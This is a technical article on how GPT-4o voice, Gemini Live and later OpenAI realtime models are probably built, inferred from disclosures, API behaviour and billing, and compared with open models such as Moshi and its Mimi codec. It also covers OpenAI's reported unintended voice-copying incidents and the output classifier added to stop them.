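# How GPT-4o voice and Gemini Live are built, as far as is known, compared with open speech-to-speech models

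## How voice assistants are built and how a closed one can be studied

A voice assistant is a program that listens to a person's speech and answers aloud. Two of the best known are ChatGPT's voice mode, made by OpenAI, and Gemini Live, made by Google. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, in conversation or by dictation. Both assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue a sequence of tokens (units from a fixed list, such as words or pieces of words). These systems are closed, meaning that OpenAI and Google publish neither the models' trained weights nor a full description of their design. Other groups have released comparable open models, which anyone can download and examine, and these are the main guide to how the closed ones might work.

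### One question, three kinds of system

Suppose a traveller asks, in a worried voice, "When does the, um, last train leave?"

A cascade handles this with three models in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, a text language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it out. According to OpenAI, the original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Before the reply can start, the system has to detect that the traveller has finished, usually with a turn detector, a small component outside the main model. If the detector takes the pause around "um" for the end, the assistant answers half a question. The language model receives only words, so the worry in the traveller's voice is lost. If the recogniser writes "plane" for "train", the later models can't check the transcript against the audio. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues,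 2025) describes how these errors compound, and how running several systems in series adds delay when the user needs only the output of the last.

A turn-based speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, so the traveller's tone and pacing can reach the part that composes the answer. OpenAI puts its Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT voice product of 2024, in this class. The turn detector remains, however, and Uberti and Malkani (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the large model could begin work only after the detector had decided the turn was over. The "um" is therefore as much of a risk as before, and the traveller still waits after "leave" while the detector confirms that the turn has ended.

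In a full-duplex system, the model processes incoming audio while it produces outgoing audio. It receives sound as it arrives, so no other component has to decide when to pass it the question, and it can produce speech or silence at every step. At the "um", it can stay silent or produce a backchannel, a short "mhmm" that doesn't take the turn. GPT-Live, OpenAI's July 2026 system, is full-duplex.

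Full-duplex systems have tended to be less intelligent than other voice systems. *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) compares systems on VoiceBench, a set of spoken tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Moshi, an open full-duplex model from 2024, scored 29.5 out of 100, against 69.7 for a simple chain of a speech recogniser and a mid-sized text model. The two use different language models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the duplex design.

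### How sound becomes something a transformer can read

The transformer, the type of neural network inside nearly all these models, works on a sequence of vectors and relates each one to all the others. The computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length. Digital speech consists of 16,000 or 24,000 amplitude measurements a second, so even a short recording makes a long sequence. *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) points out that neighbouring measurements are also strongly correlated, for reasons that have more to do with physics than with language. Speech models therefore shorten the signal first.

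One way to represent audio is with continuous features. An encoder, often taken from a speech recogniser, turns each short slice of sound into a vector of real numbers, and a small adapter maps that vector into the same space as the language model's token embeddings. This preserves more acoustic detail than discrete tokens do, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The advantage of discrete tokens is that a language model can predict them exactly as it predicts text. A model can also use different forms for input and output. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes outputs as usually discrete, while inputs may be discrete, continuous or a mixture. So for a closed system, we have to ask separately how it represents the audio it receives and the audio it produces.

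The discrete tokens usually come from a neural audio codec. Its encoder converts the waveform into a shorter series of vectors called frames, its quantizer replaces each frame with entries from a codebook (a fixed list of vectors), and its decoder turns those entries back into sound. The frame rate is the number of frames per second.

Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021), in *SoundStream*, give figures from which one can follow a single second of speech all the way through:

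1. The second starts as 24,000 samples. The encoder produces one frame for every 320 of them, which makes 75 frames, a frame rate of 75 Hz.
2. The codec has a budget of 6,000 bits per second, so each frame gets 6,000 / 75 = 80 bits.
3. A single codebook that used all 80 bits would need 2^80 entries, about a trillion trillion. No computer can store that.
4. SoundStream uses eight codebooks in sequence instead, each with 2^10 = 1,024 entries, for 10 bits apiece.
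5. Each frame becomes eight tokens, and the second of speech becomes 75 × 8 = 600.

The codebooks in step 4 are residual, so each one corrects the error left by the previous ones. For example, suppose the number to encode is 7.3 and the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second codebook with the whole numbers from −2 to 2 supplies 2, which leaves 0.3 for a third. The decoder adds up the chosen entries. SoundStream does the same with vectors.

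Six hundred tokens is a lot for a second in which an English speaker gets through perhaps three words. Codec designers can lower the frame rate, use fewer codebooks, or both. The bitrate is the frame rate times the bits per frame, and *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) stresses that two codecs with the same bitrate can still set a language model quite different problems. BigCodec and Mimi (the codec inside Moshi) are a good pair to compare:

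| Codec and setting | Frames per second | Codebooks | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundStream, example above | 75 | 8 | 600 | 6,000 |
| SoundStream, as used in AudioLM | 50 | 4 | 200 | 2,000 |
| BigCodec | 80 | 1 | 80 | 1,040 |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 | 100 | 1,100 |

With BigCodec the model takes 80 simple steps a second. With Mimi it takes 12.5, but has to settle eight tokens at each.

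Tokens also differ in what they carry. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds. Acoustic tokens, from SoundStream, carry voice, tone and sound quality. Semantic tokens came from a network that had learned to fill in masked stretches of speech; the researchers grouped its internal vectors into clusters and used the cluster numbers as tokens, 25 a second. In a test of telling apart near-identical sounds from one speaker, such as "bit" and "bet", semantic tokens had an error rate of 6.7% and acoustic tokens 22.4%. Acoustic tokens gave better reconstructed sound, scoring 3.3 against 1.1 on a measure where higher is better. A language model trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker's voice and even the character of the room, but much of what it produced was close to babble. AudioLM therefore generates semantic tokens first, then acoustic tokens conditioned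 on them. A second of speech takes 225 tokens, 25 semantic and 200 acoustic.

The name "semantic" is slightly misleading, since these tokens track speech sounds rather than meaning, and Arora and colleagues prefer "phonetic". *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division into semantic and acoustic tokens is too crude, because some acoustic codecs capture linguistic content and people have generated usable speech from semantic tokens. In several newer codecs, including Mimi, the first codebook is trained to carry the phonetic content and the others carry the rest.

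The backbone, a large transformer between input and output, does most of the computation. After each layer, it holds a vector at each position, called the hidden state, which encodes what the network has computed so far. Other components can read this vector directly. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes thinker-talker designs, in which one part writes text and a separate part produces speech from the first part's hidden states, so the speech part can receive more information than the words alone contain. A detokenizer, which is the codec's decoder when the model uses codec tokens, produces the final waveform.

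### Turn detectors, barge-in and response latency

OpenAI documents two types of turn detector in its Realtime API, the interface through which programmers build on its voice models. The simpler one uses volume to detect silence and ends the turn when the silence lasts long enough. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Silence Detection VAD*, lists the default wait as 500 milliseconds. The other adds a model that estimates from the speech how likely it is that the user has finished. If the audio trails off in "uhhm", the estimate is low and the system waits longer, though OpenAI warns that this can increase latency. With either detector, a shorter wait makes the assistant respond faster but can cut users off.

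The wait adds to the response latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the assistant's. The latency also includes the time the model takes to produce its first output, the time to turn that output into sound, and the network delay. Lu and colleagues estimate that the latency of systems with an external detector is at least about 500 milliseconds, even when the detector itself takes only 100.

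Barge-in, when the user speaks over the assistant, does not require a model that listens while it talks. A detector that notices speech during a reply can have the server cut the reply off, and the model need not process any of that speech until the user stops. A developer's bug report on Google's forum, *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, describes a case where barge-in failed. The server sent its interruption signal only if the user began to speak after the assistant had started. If the user was already speaking when the assistant started, the assistant finished its reply. This is one developer's account of one preview model, but the pattern suggests that a rule in the surrounding software controls interruptions.

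The decision to speak can also be made closer to the model. Lu and colleagues sort systems by where this decision is made: in an external module, in a small predictor that reads the backbone's hidden state, or in the stream of tokens that the model generates. MinMo, a model from Alibaba, uses a predictor of the second kind to decide whether to reply or wait while the system is silent, and whether to yield or keep talking while it speaks.

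### Four grades of evidence

Anyone can look all this up for an open model, but studying a closed one means relying on four kinds of evidence, some more trustworthy than others.

The company's own statement comes first because the company knows how its product is built. OpenAI wrote that Advanced Voice Mode processed and generated audio within a single model, which is strong evidence against a cascade. The statement leaves out the codec, the frame rate and whether the model wrote text alongside its speech. Companies also choose what to disclose, and OpenAI made this statement in a post promoting the product's replacement, so its remarks on how rigid the old product felt should be discounted somewhat, and its remarks on structure less.

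The documented interface comes next. It consists of the settings and messages that outside programmers rely on and would complain about if they were wrong. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* states that turn detection is on by default in speech-to-speech sessions and can be switched off, so the detector is a separable part. Elsewhere in the documentation, OpenAI explains that a separate recogniser produces the transcript of the user's speech, and that the transcript is only a "rough guide" to how the voice model interpreted the audio. Without that note, an outsider might easily mistake a transcript error for an error by the voice model.

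Measured behaviour is what outsiders can time, count and repeat, so using it doesn't require trusting the company. But it describes the whole product as it reaches the user, so outsiders have to infer the design from it.

Outside speculation is the weakest grade, and this subject has a good example of how it fails. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, and people could interrupt it in mid-sentence. Lu and colleagues recount that many took this as proof of a model that listened and spoke at once, and that a race to replicate it followed. OpenAI's posts of 2026 describe the product that came out of it as turn-based. (Strictly, they describe the product and not the demonstration, so a little room for doubt remains.)

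### Why behaviour underdetermines architecture

The 2024 mistake was understandable, since different designs can behave alike. The clearest example is *DuplexCascade*, in which Yang, Fujita and Sudo built a cascade with no turn detector. A recogniser runs continuously, and every 0.6 seconds it sends whatever it has transcribed to a text language model. The model replies either with words or with a control marker indicating that the user is still talking, is interrupting, or was only backchannelling. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a test of conversational timing, this system made the right choice about taking the turn 86% of the time. Gemini Live scored 78% and Moshi, which is full-duplex by design, scored 40%, largely because it started talking in nearly every pause. The figures for Gemini Live and Moshi come from earlier publications, not a new run. Anyone guessing the architectures from these scores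 would take *DuplexCascade* for the speech-to-speech model and Moshi for the cascade. One variant of *DuplexCascade* even produces backchannels, by playing a pre-synthesised clip.

Other behaviours are also unreliable evidence of how a system is built. A system that seems to listen and speak at once may be alternating quickly between short slices of input and output, which *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025) calls pseudo-full-duplex. A reply that suits a sad voice doesn't prove that the language model received audio. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a separate emotion recogniser passes a style vector to a text model, which then controls how the speech synthesiser sounds.

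A model that takes in audio directly can also behave much like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares speech models that take in audio and answer in text with cascades that use the same language model. On tasks that need only the words, one of these models, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its cascade. When both got a news topic wrong, they picked the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also recovered the transcript from the model's hidden states and found that the model needed this internal text to do its tasks. Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar design, differed much more from its cascade. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Billa could compare only outputs, and the cascade used a different language model, which can by itself make two systems look less alike than they are.

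The software around the model also affects what a listener hears. Uberti and Malkani explain that when packets of sound arrive late, the transport layer of OpenAI's system stretches the audio slightly and then speeds it up to catch up. Odd pacing may therefore have nothing to do with the model. OpenAI also runs safeguards that can steer or end a reply while the model is speaking.

Behaviour is better for ruling designs out than for confirming them. A cascade that passes on only a transcript can't respond differently to two recordings with the same words, so a system that reliably does so has some other channel. Similarly, a system that answers in 300 milliseconds can't be using a detector that waits for 500 milliseconds of silence. Speed seems harder for a cascade to imitate than polite turn-taking. After an ordinary end of turn, *DuplexCascade* took 1.7 seconds to start speaking, while Moshi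 took under 0.3. But its variant with backchannels narrowed the gap by starting in 0.57 seconds, and a slow reply could just as easily come from the network as from the design.

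## What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o voice and its Realtime API, 2024 to mid-2026

### From three models to one

The cascade behind the original ChatGPT voice mode was slow. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of May 13, gives its average latency as 2.8 seconds when GPT-3.5 wrote the replies and 5.4 seconds when the larger GPT-4 did. If both versions used the same recogniser and text-to-speech model, which OpenAI describes as "simple" models, the extra 2.6 seconds came from the language model. In that case, roughly half the wait with GPT-4 or more was the time it took to start a reply. GPT-4 also missed the user's tone, background noise and the presence of several speakers, and it couldn't laugh or sing.

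OpenAI built GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") to replace the whole chain of separate models. The company said it had trained a single model end to end across text, vision and audio, and that the same neural network processes all inputs and outputs. It reported that the model could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 milliseconds on average, and compared these times with human response times in conversation. The first release accepted text and images but produced only text, and OpenAI promised a test version of the new voice mode within weeks.

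The two latency figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say when it started timing. An average of 320 milliseconds from the end of the user's speech is incompatible with the 500-millisecond wait in the sample settings of OpenAI's later developer documentation. So OpenAI either timed the model from when it received a finished turn, or used a much quicker detector than the one in those settings. In the first case, 320 milliseconds is the model's response time alone, and a user would have waited considerably longer. It's also unclear whether OpenAI measured the older figures of 2.8 and 5.4 seconds from the same point, so the apparent seventeenfold speed-up over GPT-4 may be partly due to a change in measurement.

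### What OpenAI left out of the system card

The main technical document on GPT-4o is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 8, 2024), a report on the model's safety testing. It describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model". An autoregressive model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. GPT-4o therefore produces speech in the same general way as a language model produces text, though the description doesn't specify what the pieces are.

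The phrase "end to end" is also imprecise. It could mean that OpenAI trained every component jointly, from the incoming waveform to the outgoing one, or that one transformer learned from text, images and audio together while a separately trained codec converted sound into tokens and back. AudioLM, for instance, took its audio tokens from networks that its makers had already trained. Most people would still describe a system of this second type as one model that processes everything.

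The system card leaves the following open:

- the size of the model, in parameters or in any other unit
- how it represents incoming audio (as discrete tokens or continuous features, and at what frame rate)
- which codec or other decoder turns its output into a waveform, and how much of the work that decoder does
- whether the model writes text before or alongside its speech
- what decides that the user has finished speaking

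OpenAI's list of GPT-4o contributors names four leads for "Encoders", three for "Decoders" and three for "Interruptions". So different people built different parts of the single neural network, though some of the encoders and decoders may be for images, since the names appear under a general multimodal heading. Two of the three interruption leads also led audio training, Alexis Conneau for pre-training and Yu Zhang for post-training. This suggests that OpenAI handled interruptions at least partly by training the model, and not only in the app. The evidence is thin, since a credit doesn't describe what anyone built.

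As a safety check, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model over transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's speech, and blocked a reply if either transcript contained seriously harmful language. A speech-to-speech product can therefore transcribe both input and output without being a cascade, which makes it harder to infer the architecture from the product.

### When the model copied its user's voice

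In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o spoke in a voice like the user's. OpenAI published a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

According to the system card, the model's voice normally comes from a sample in the system message, which gives the model its instructions at the start of a conversation. During post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour), OpenAI used ideal replies in that voice. GPT-4o thus learned to continue in a voice taken from the audio in its context, which also contains recordings of the user.

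A footnote in the web edition of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) links some of the incidents to short, often inaudible messages from users coughing or talking in a noisy car. OpenAI adds that its realtime audio deployment requires more user and assistant turns than text chat, and that those turns are more often truncated or malformed. A garbled turn may plausibly have left it unclear who should speak next, so the model generated the wrong speaker. OpenAI doesn't state this explanation, but I'd expect something like it from any model that learns to continue conversations.

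The footnote also shows that the deployment was turn-based, because it ran on user and assistant turns, so the belief in 2024 that GPT-4o listened while it spoke was mistaken. OpenAI had disclosed this in writing by August 2024, nearly two years before it described Advanced Voice Mode as a single turn-based model.

OpenAI's remedy was a standalone classifier that compares GPT-4o's voice with the chosen preset voice as the model generates speech, and blocks the output if they don't match. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests, a recall of 1.0. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. The test material included other preset voices, human recordings, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt.

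These figures don't show how many normal conversations the classifier cuts off for each faulty one, because that depends on how common the fault is. If half the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if the fault occurred in one real conversation in a thousand, the classifier would end around 40 good conversations for every bad one. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of test conversations, so the true ratio could be far better, but it concedes that the system disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary.

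### Which designs survive the incident

The incident rules out a design in which GPT-4o sends only words to a text-to-speech engine with a few fixed voices, because that engine would receive no information about a stranger's voice and so couldn't imitate it. The classifier also suggests that GPT-4o doesn't work this way, since OpenAI would have had little reason to check every reply for the wrong speaker if the voice were a fixed setting in a synthesiser.

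The incident does not entirely rule out a separate synthesiser. Some text-to-speech engines take a short recording along with the text and speak in the recorded voice. OpenAI had its own text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, and considered its impersonation risks very similar to GPT-4o's. A cascade ending in such an engine could copy a user's voice if the software gave it the wrong recording. The evidence against such a cascade is OpenAI's statement that one network processes all inputs and outputs, not the incident itself.

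At least three designs fit both the statement and the incident:

1. The backbone predicts codec tokens that carry the voice as well as the words, and a fairly simple decoder turns them into sound.
2. The backbone predicts coarser tokens that carry mainly the speech sounds, and a more powerful decoder adds the voice, which it takes from a sample in the context.
3. The model has a thinker-talker design, and the hidden states that its speech part reads contain traces of how the user sounded.

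Other passages in the system card are slight evidence for the first design. OpenAI built filters to block outputs containing music, instructed the early version of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing, and said the generated audio might include background noises and sound effects. Tokens that carry only speech sounds would represent music poorly. But OpenAI may have added the music filter as a precaution, and a good decoder might produce some of these noises on its own.

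The programmer Simon Willison (2024) went further in *GPT-4o System Card*, concluding that the model can evidently produce almost any voice imaginable and that OpenAI had restricted this ability. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the model can produce some voices outside the preset list, including those of people it has just heard.

### What the turn detector's settings reveal

In October 2024 OpenAI opened its voice models to outside programmers through the Realtime API. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) states that the API uses the same version of GPT-4o as Advanced Voice Mode. Evidence about the model in one product therefore applies to the other, although the software around the model may differ.

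The default turn detector has three main settings. OpenAI's sample configuration sets the loudness threshold to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the silence that ends a turn to 500 milliseconds, and prefix padding to 300 milliseconds. OpenAI's guide doesn't label the 500 milliseconds as the default, but the forum user quoted earlier does.

Of the three settings, prefix padding reveals the most about how the model receives audio. It tells the server to include the 300 milliseconds of audio before the point where speech was detected. Without it, the model could miss the first consonant. A model that received the microphone's signal continuously wouldn't need this setting, because it would already have that audio. OpenAI also notes in its guide to costs that the detector effectively filters out empty audio, so developers don't pay for it. In the normal configuration, then, the model gets clips of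 speech with the silences between them removed. This agrees with Uberti and Malkani, who wrote in 2026 that earlier systems represented each turn as a discrete blob of audio.

The ChatGPT app may not have used the same 500-millisecond wait, because OpenAI could have tuned its own product differently. The model also doesn't need this detector, since a developer can mark the end of each turn with a button instead.

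The alternative detector, which estimates whether the user has finished, has an eagerness setting. At "low" it gives users more time, at "high" it ends the turn as soon as possible, and the default is in between. OpenAI describes this detector inconsistently, in the same passage, as a classifier that judges by the user's words and as one that scores the input audio. If the classifier relies on words, some form of speech recognition has to run before the voice model starts, even in a speech-to-speech system.

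### Replies that run ahead of the listener

A further setting makes the server interrupt the assistant's reply when the detector picks up new speech. By then, the server has usually generated more of the reply than the user has heard because, OpenAI explains, it produces audio faster than real time. The forum thread *Realtime API Details (Costs, Usage, etc.)* describes an experiment in which a developer asked the model to count to 100 and said "stop" when it had spoken the numbers 1 to 5. The server had already sent 1 to 38.

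After an interruption, the developer's program sends a truncation message to correct the record of the conversation. Microsoft's documentation of the same message describes a field that sets how many milliseconds of audio to keep. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a user quotes OpenAI's explanation that the server also deletes the reply's text transcript, so that the context contains no text the listener hasn't heard. The user had wanted a transcript trimmed to the words actually spoken, and complained of not getting one.

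The head start is some of the best evidence against the idea that GPT-4o listened while it spoke. A full-duplex model can't generate the next 20 seconds in advance, because it would need 20 seconds of the user's audio that don't exist yet. A model that has reached 38 while the listener is hearing 5 composed those numbers without any knowledge of what the user was doing in the meantime. (The developer doesn't specify whether the server had sent the audio for all 38 numbers or only the transcript, but OpenAI's remark about speed concerns audio.)

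The server deletes the whole transcript instead of trimming it, which suggests that it has no record of which words match which audio. If the model kept the text and audio aligned, the server could cut both at the same place. This is weaker evidence, though, because OpenAI may just have chosen the option that was easier to program.

### Two transcripts with different origins

The Realtime API can supply a transcript of each side of the conversation, and it's important to keep the two apart.

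OpenAI warns developers that the transcript of the user's speech, which a separate recogniser produces, may arrive before or after the events of the reply. This is the strongest evidence that the voice model doesn't depend on the transcript, because a model can't base its answer on text that doesn't exist yet. The transcript is also optional, and OpenAI charges for it at the rates of the model that produced it.

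The voice model can still turn a user's speech into text when a developer asks for it. In a guide for developers, OpenAI suggests having the realtime model itself transcribe the user, as a side task outside the conversation. Among the advantages OpenAI lists are that the transcript reflects the same model that composes the reply, and that the model can use earlier parts of the conversation, for example to spell a name correctly. The guide doesn't cover whether the model also converts speech to text internally before an ordinary spoken reply.

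The transcript of the assistant's speech seems to have another origin. In the usage report for a reply, OpenAI counts text tokens and audio tokens side by side. One sample report lists 30 text tokens and 91 audio tokens. Another example shows what happens to such text afterwards:

1. The developer provides 100 text tokens of instructions, and the user speaks for two seconds, which makes 20 audio tokens.
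2. The assistant's reply consists of 20 audio tokens and 10 text tokens.
3. The user speaks again, for 25 audio tokens.
4. The input for the second reply now contains 110 text tokens: the 100 from the instructions and the 10 from the assistant's first reply.

So the text of the assistant's speech stays in the model's context alongside the audio, which is why the truncation message has to delete it. OpenAI bills this text as part of the voice model's output and bills the user's transcript separately.

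The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o generates the text of its reply as well as the audio. This is an inference, and a second recogniser that transcribes the assistant's audio could produce a similar bill if OpenAI counted its output that way. If GPT-4o does generate the text, the totals don't show whether it writes the whole sentence first, alternates between short runs of text and audio, or produces both at every step.

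### Ten tokens a second in, twenty tokens out

OpenAI's prices gave the first indication of how it counts audio tokens. In October 2024 it charged $100 per million audio input tokens and estimated the cost at $0.06 a minute, which implies 600 tokens a minute, or 10 a second. For audio output it charged $200 per million tokens and estimated $0.24 a minute, which implies 1,200 tokens a minute, or 20 a second. OpenAI's guide to costs now gives the same rates directly, as one token per 100 milliseconds of user audio and one per 50 milliseconds of assistant audio.

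These billing rates may not be the frame rates of GPT-4o's encoder and codec, because OpenAI can charge for audio in any unit it chooses. One token per 50 milliseconds is a round number, so it may have been chosen for convenience in billing.

Two facts suggest that a billed audio token may be one position in the backbone's sequence. OpenAI warns that its counts include special tokens as well as content, so a message with 10 text tokens may count as 12. This is what happens when software counts the actual sequence that goes into a model. Audio tokens also use up the context window, the maximum amount of material the model can take into account, at the same rate as text tokens. However, OpenAI could just as easily enforce its limits in billing units.

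Suppose the model does take 20 steps for each second of speech it produces, with one token per step. To match Mimi's 1,100 bits a second, each token would have to carry 55 bits. A single codebook would then need 2^55 entries, about 36 million billion, so a token at this rate can't be one entry from a single codebook and still carry as much detail as Mimi's tokens do. Each billed token could instead stand for a frame of several codebook entries that OpenAI counts as one token. Or each could be a single coarse token, at a rate close to AudioLM's 25 semantic tokens a second, with a powerful decoder filling in the voice and fine detail. If neither is the case, the billed tokens don't correspond to the model's steps.

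In OpenAI's example, the assistant's 20 audio tokens still count as about 20 when they return as input for the next turn. A second of sound in the input therefore counts as 10 tokens if the user spoke it and 20 if the assistant did. This would make sense if the model stored the two kinds of audio differently, with an encoder compressing the user's speech into ten vectors a second and the assistant's speech staying in the form in which the model generated it. Many open models have this split between continuous input and discrete output. For GPT-4o this is a reasonable guess, but only the billing supports it.

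### gpt-realtime and its successors

OpenAI updated its developer models in several steps. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announced a new speech-to-speech model on August 28, 2025. The announcement's only statement about architecture is that the Realtime API processes and generates audio "directly through a single model and API", which restates the claim about GPT-4o.

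gpt-realtime scored 82.8% on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's December 2024 model. On a spoken test of following instructions over several turns, the score rose from 20.6% to 30.5%. The new model could also keep talking while it waited for an outside tool to return a result. This was an early feature similar to delegation, but the developer's program did the work in the background, and the conversation still proceeded in turns.

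OpenAI didn't say which language model gpt-realtime came from. Willison (2025), in *Introducing gpt-realtime*, had expected a relative of GPT-5, then the company's newest model, but found that the specifications matched the old GPT-4o voice model. The knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, was still October 2023, while GPT-5's was September 2024. The specifications changed only with the next major version:

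| Model | Released | Context window, tokens | Longest reply, tokens | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-realtime-preview | October 2024 | 32,000 | 4,096 | October 2023 |
| gpt-realtime | August 2025 | 32,000 | 4,096 | October 2023 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | May 2026 | 128,000 | 32,000 | September 2024 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | July 2026 | 128,000 | 32,000 | September 2024 |

The table suggests that gpt-realtime was a further-trained GPT-4o and that GPT-Realtime-2 has a newer base. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) calls GPT-Realtime-2 its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". This phrase describes how well the model reasons and doesn't identify which model it was built from, but GPT-Realtime-2 also has the same knowledge cutoff month as GPT-5. The two models are therefore likely related, though OpenAI could have trained a separate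 model on data from the same period.

GPT-Realtime-2 is the first model in this line for which OpenAI documents a stage of reasoning between listening and speaking. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *gpt-realtime-2*, lists support for reasoning tokens, which a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Developers choose among five levels of effort, from "minimal" to "xhigh", with "low" as the default. More reasoning delays the first audio, which arrives after 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Developers can turn on short opening phrases, such as "let me check that", to fill the wait.

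If the reasoning tokens are text, as they are in OpenAI's text models, GPT-Realtime-2 generates hidden text before it speaks, at least at the higher reasoning levels. It would still be unclear whether the model then generates its spoken words as text first. We can't assume GPT-4o had this reasoning stage, since it offered no such setting.

The 2.1 versions followed on July 6, 2026. Polinder (2026), in *OpenAI releases gpt-realtime-2.1 voice models*, relays OpenAI's statement that better caching had cut the 95th-percentile latency of its realtime voice models, the delay that only the slowest 5% of replies exceed, by at least 25%. Caching saves the server from recomputing earlier parts of a conversation, so a gain of this type needs no change to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* describes the smaller version as a "distilled" reasoning model, meaning that it was trained to imitate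 a larger one. The term does not describe how the model handles sound. OpenAI did not describe the audio encoder, the codec or the decoder in any of these releases.

GPT-4o is no longer OpenAI's main voice model. For developers, gpt-realtime took over from the GPT-4o preview model in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live became the default for voice in July 2026. OpenAI kept Advanced Voice Mode as a legacy option, partly because GPT-Live could not yet handle video or screen sharing. OpenAI did not name the model behind that legacy mode in its post, so it may still be GPT-4o or may be a successor.

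## Moshi: two audio streams and the Mimi codec

The Paris research lab Kyutai unveiled its voice model, Moshi, seven weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues date the unveiling to July 3, 2024, and the release of the weights and technical report to that September. The report, *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), provides most of the information about Moshi that OpenAI's system card omitted about GPT-4o. Arora and colleagues call Moshi the first open-source model of its kind that could hold a spoken conversation in real time.

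Moshi consists of the Mimi codec, a backbone model and a depth transformer. The backbone started out as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. The depth transformer is much smaller. It sits between the backbone and the codec and generates all of Moshi's audio tokens.

### Mimi: eight tokens every 80 milliseconds

Mimi's encoder receives 24,000 samples a second and shortens the signal in five stages, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2. These factors multiply to 1,920, so each frame covers 1,920 samples, or 80 milliseconds, and Mimi produces 12.5 frames a second. The encoder is causal, meaning that each frame depends only on sound that has already arrived. A codec that used later audio would have to wait for it, which is a problem in a live conversation.

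The bitrate follows from the size of the codebooks:

1. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, which is 2^11, so choosing one takes 11 bits.
2. Mimi uses eight codebooks, so a frame takes 8 × 11 = 88 bits.
3. At 12.5 frames a second, that makes 88 × 12.5 = 1,100 bits, or 1.1 kbit/s.

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sample rate takes 384 kbit/s, about 350 times as much.

The first codebook carries the semantic content. AudioLM took its semantic tokens from a separate network, and such networks usually need later audio to produce a token. Défossez and colleagues wanted the same information from a causal encoder, so they trained Mimi to imitate WavLM, one such network. They averaged WavLM's vectors down to 12.5 a second and penalised Mimi when the output of its first codebook, after a linear projection, pointed in a different direction from those vectors. WavLM can use later audio because Mimi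 only needs it during training.

This worked, but it made the sound worse. The first codebook's error rate on a test of telling near-identical sounds apart fell from 23.3% to 6.5%, while listeners' ratings of the reconstructed audio fell from 65.9 to 57.8 out of 100. Kyutai attributes the drop in ratings to the residual design, in which the later codebooks have to build on whatever the first one leaves over. In the final design, the semantic codebook therefore works in parallel with a separate residual chain of seven acoustic codebooks, and the decoder adds the two results. The error rate rose slightly to 8.1%, and the rating recovered to 64.0.

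Changing the training objective mattered more for sound quality. Codecs are usually trained partly to match the original recording and partly to fool a second network, which is trained to tell real audio from reconstructed audio. When Kyutai dropped the matching objective, listeners' ratings rose from 58.8 to 81.0, against 90.6 for the original recordings. A standard automatic measure of similarity to the original fell sharply, so relying on that measure would have meant rejecting the codec listeners preferred.

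### One 80-millisecond step

Moshi handles 17 tokens per frame: eight for the user's audio, eight for its own audio and one for the text of its own speech. A single transformer that processed them one at a time would need 17 × 12.5 = 212.5 steps a second. Moshi instead runs the large backbone once per frame and uses the depth transformer for the tokens within the frame. The depth transformer has six layers, compared with 32 in the backbone.

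One step goes like this:

1. Mimi encodes the latest 80 milliseconds from the user's microphone into eight tokens.
2. Moshi looks up a vector for each of those tokens, for the eight audio tokens it last generated and for its last text token. It adds the 17 vectors together into one.
3. The backbone takes in this sum, along with what it has stored from earlier steps, and produces a hidden state.
4. A linear layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next text token, and the software samples one.
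5. The depth transformer takes the hidden state and the text token and generates the semantic token. It then generates the seven acoustic tokens in order, each conditioned on the ones before it.
6. Mimi's decoder turns audio tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound.

In symbols, let $V_{s,k}$ be the token in stream $k$ at step $s$, and let $E_k$ be the table of vectors for that stream. The backbone computes

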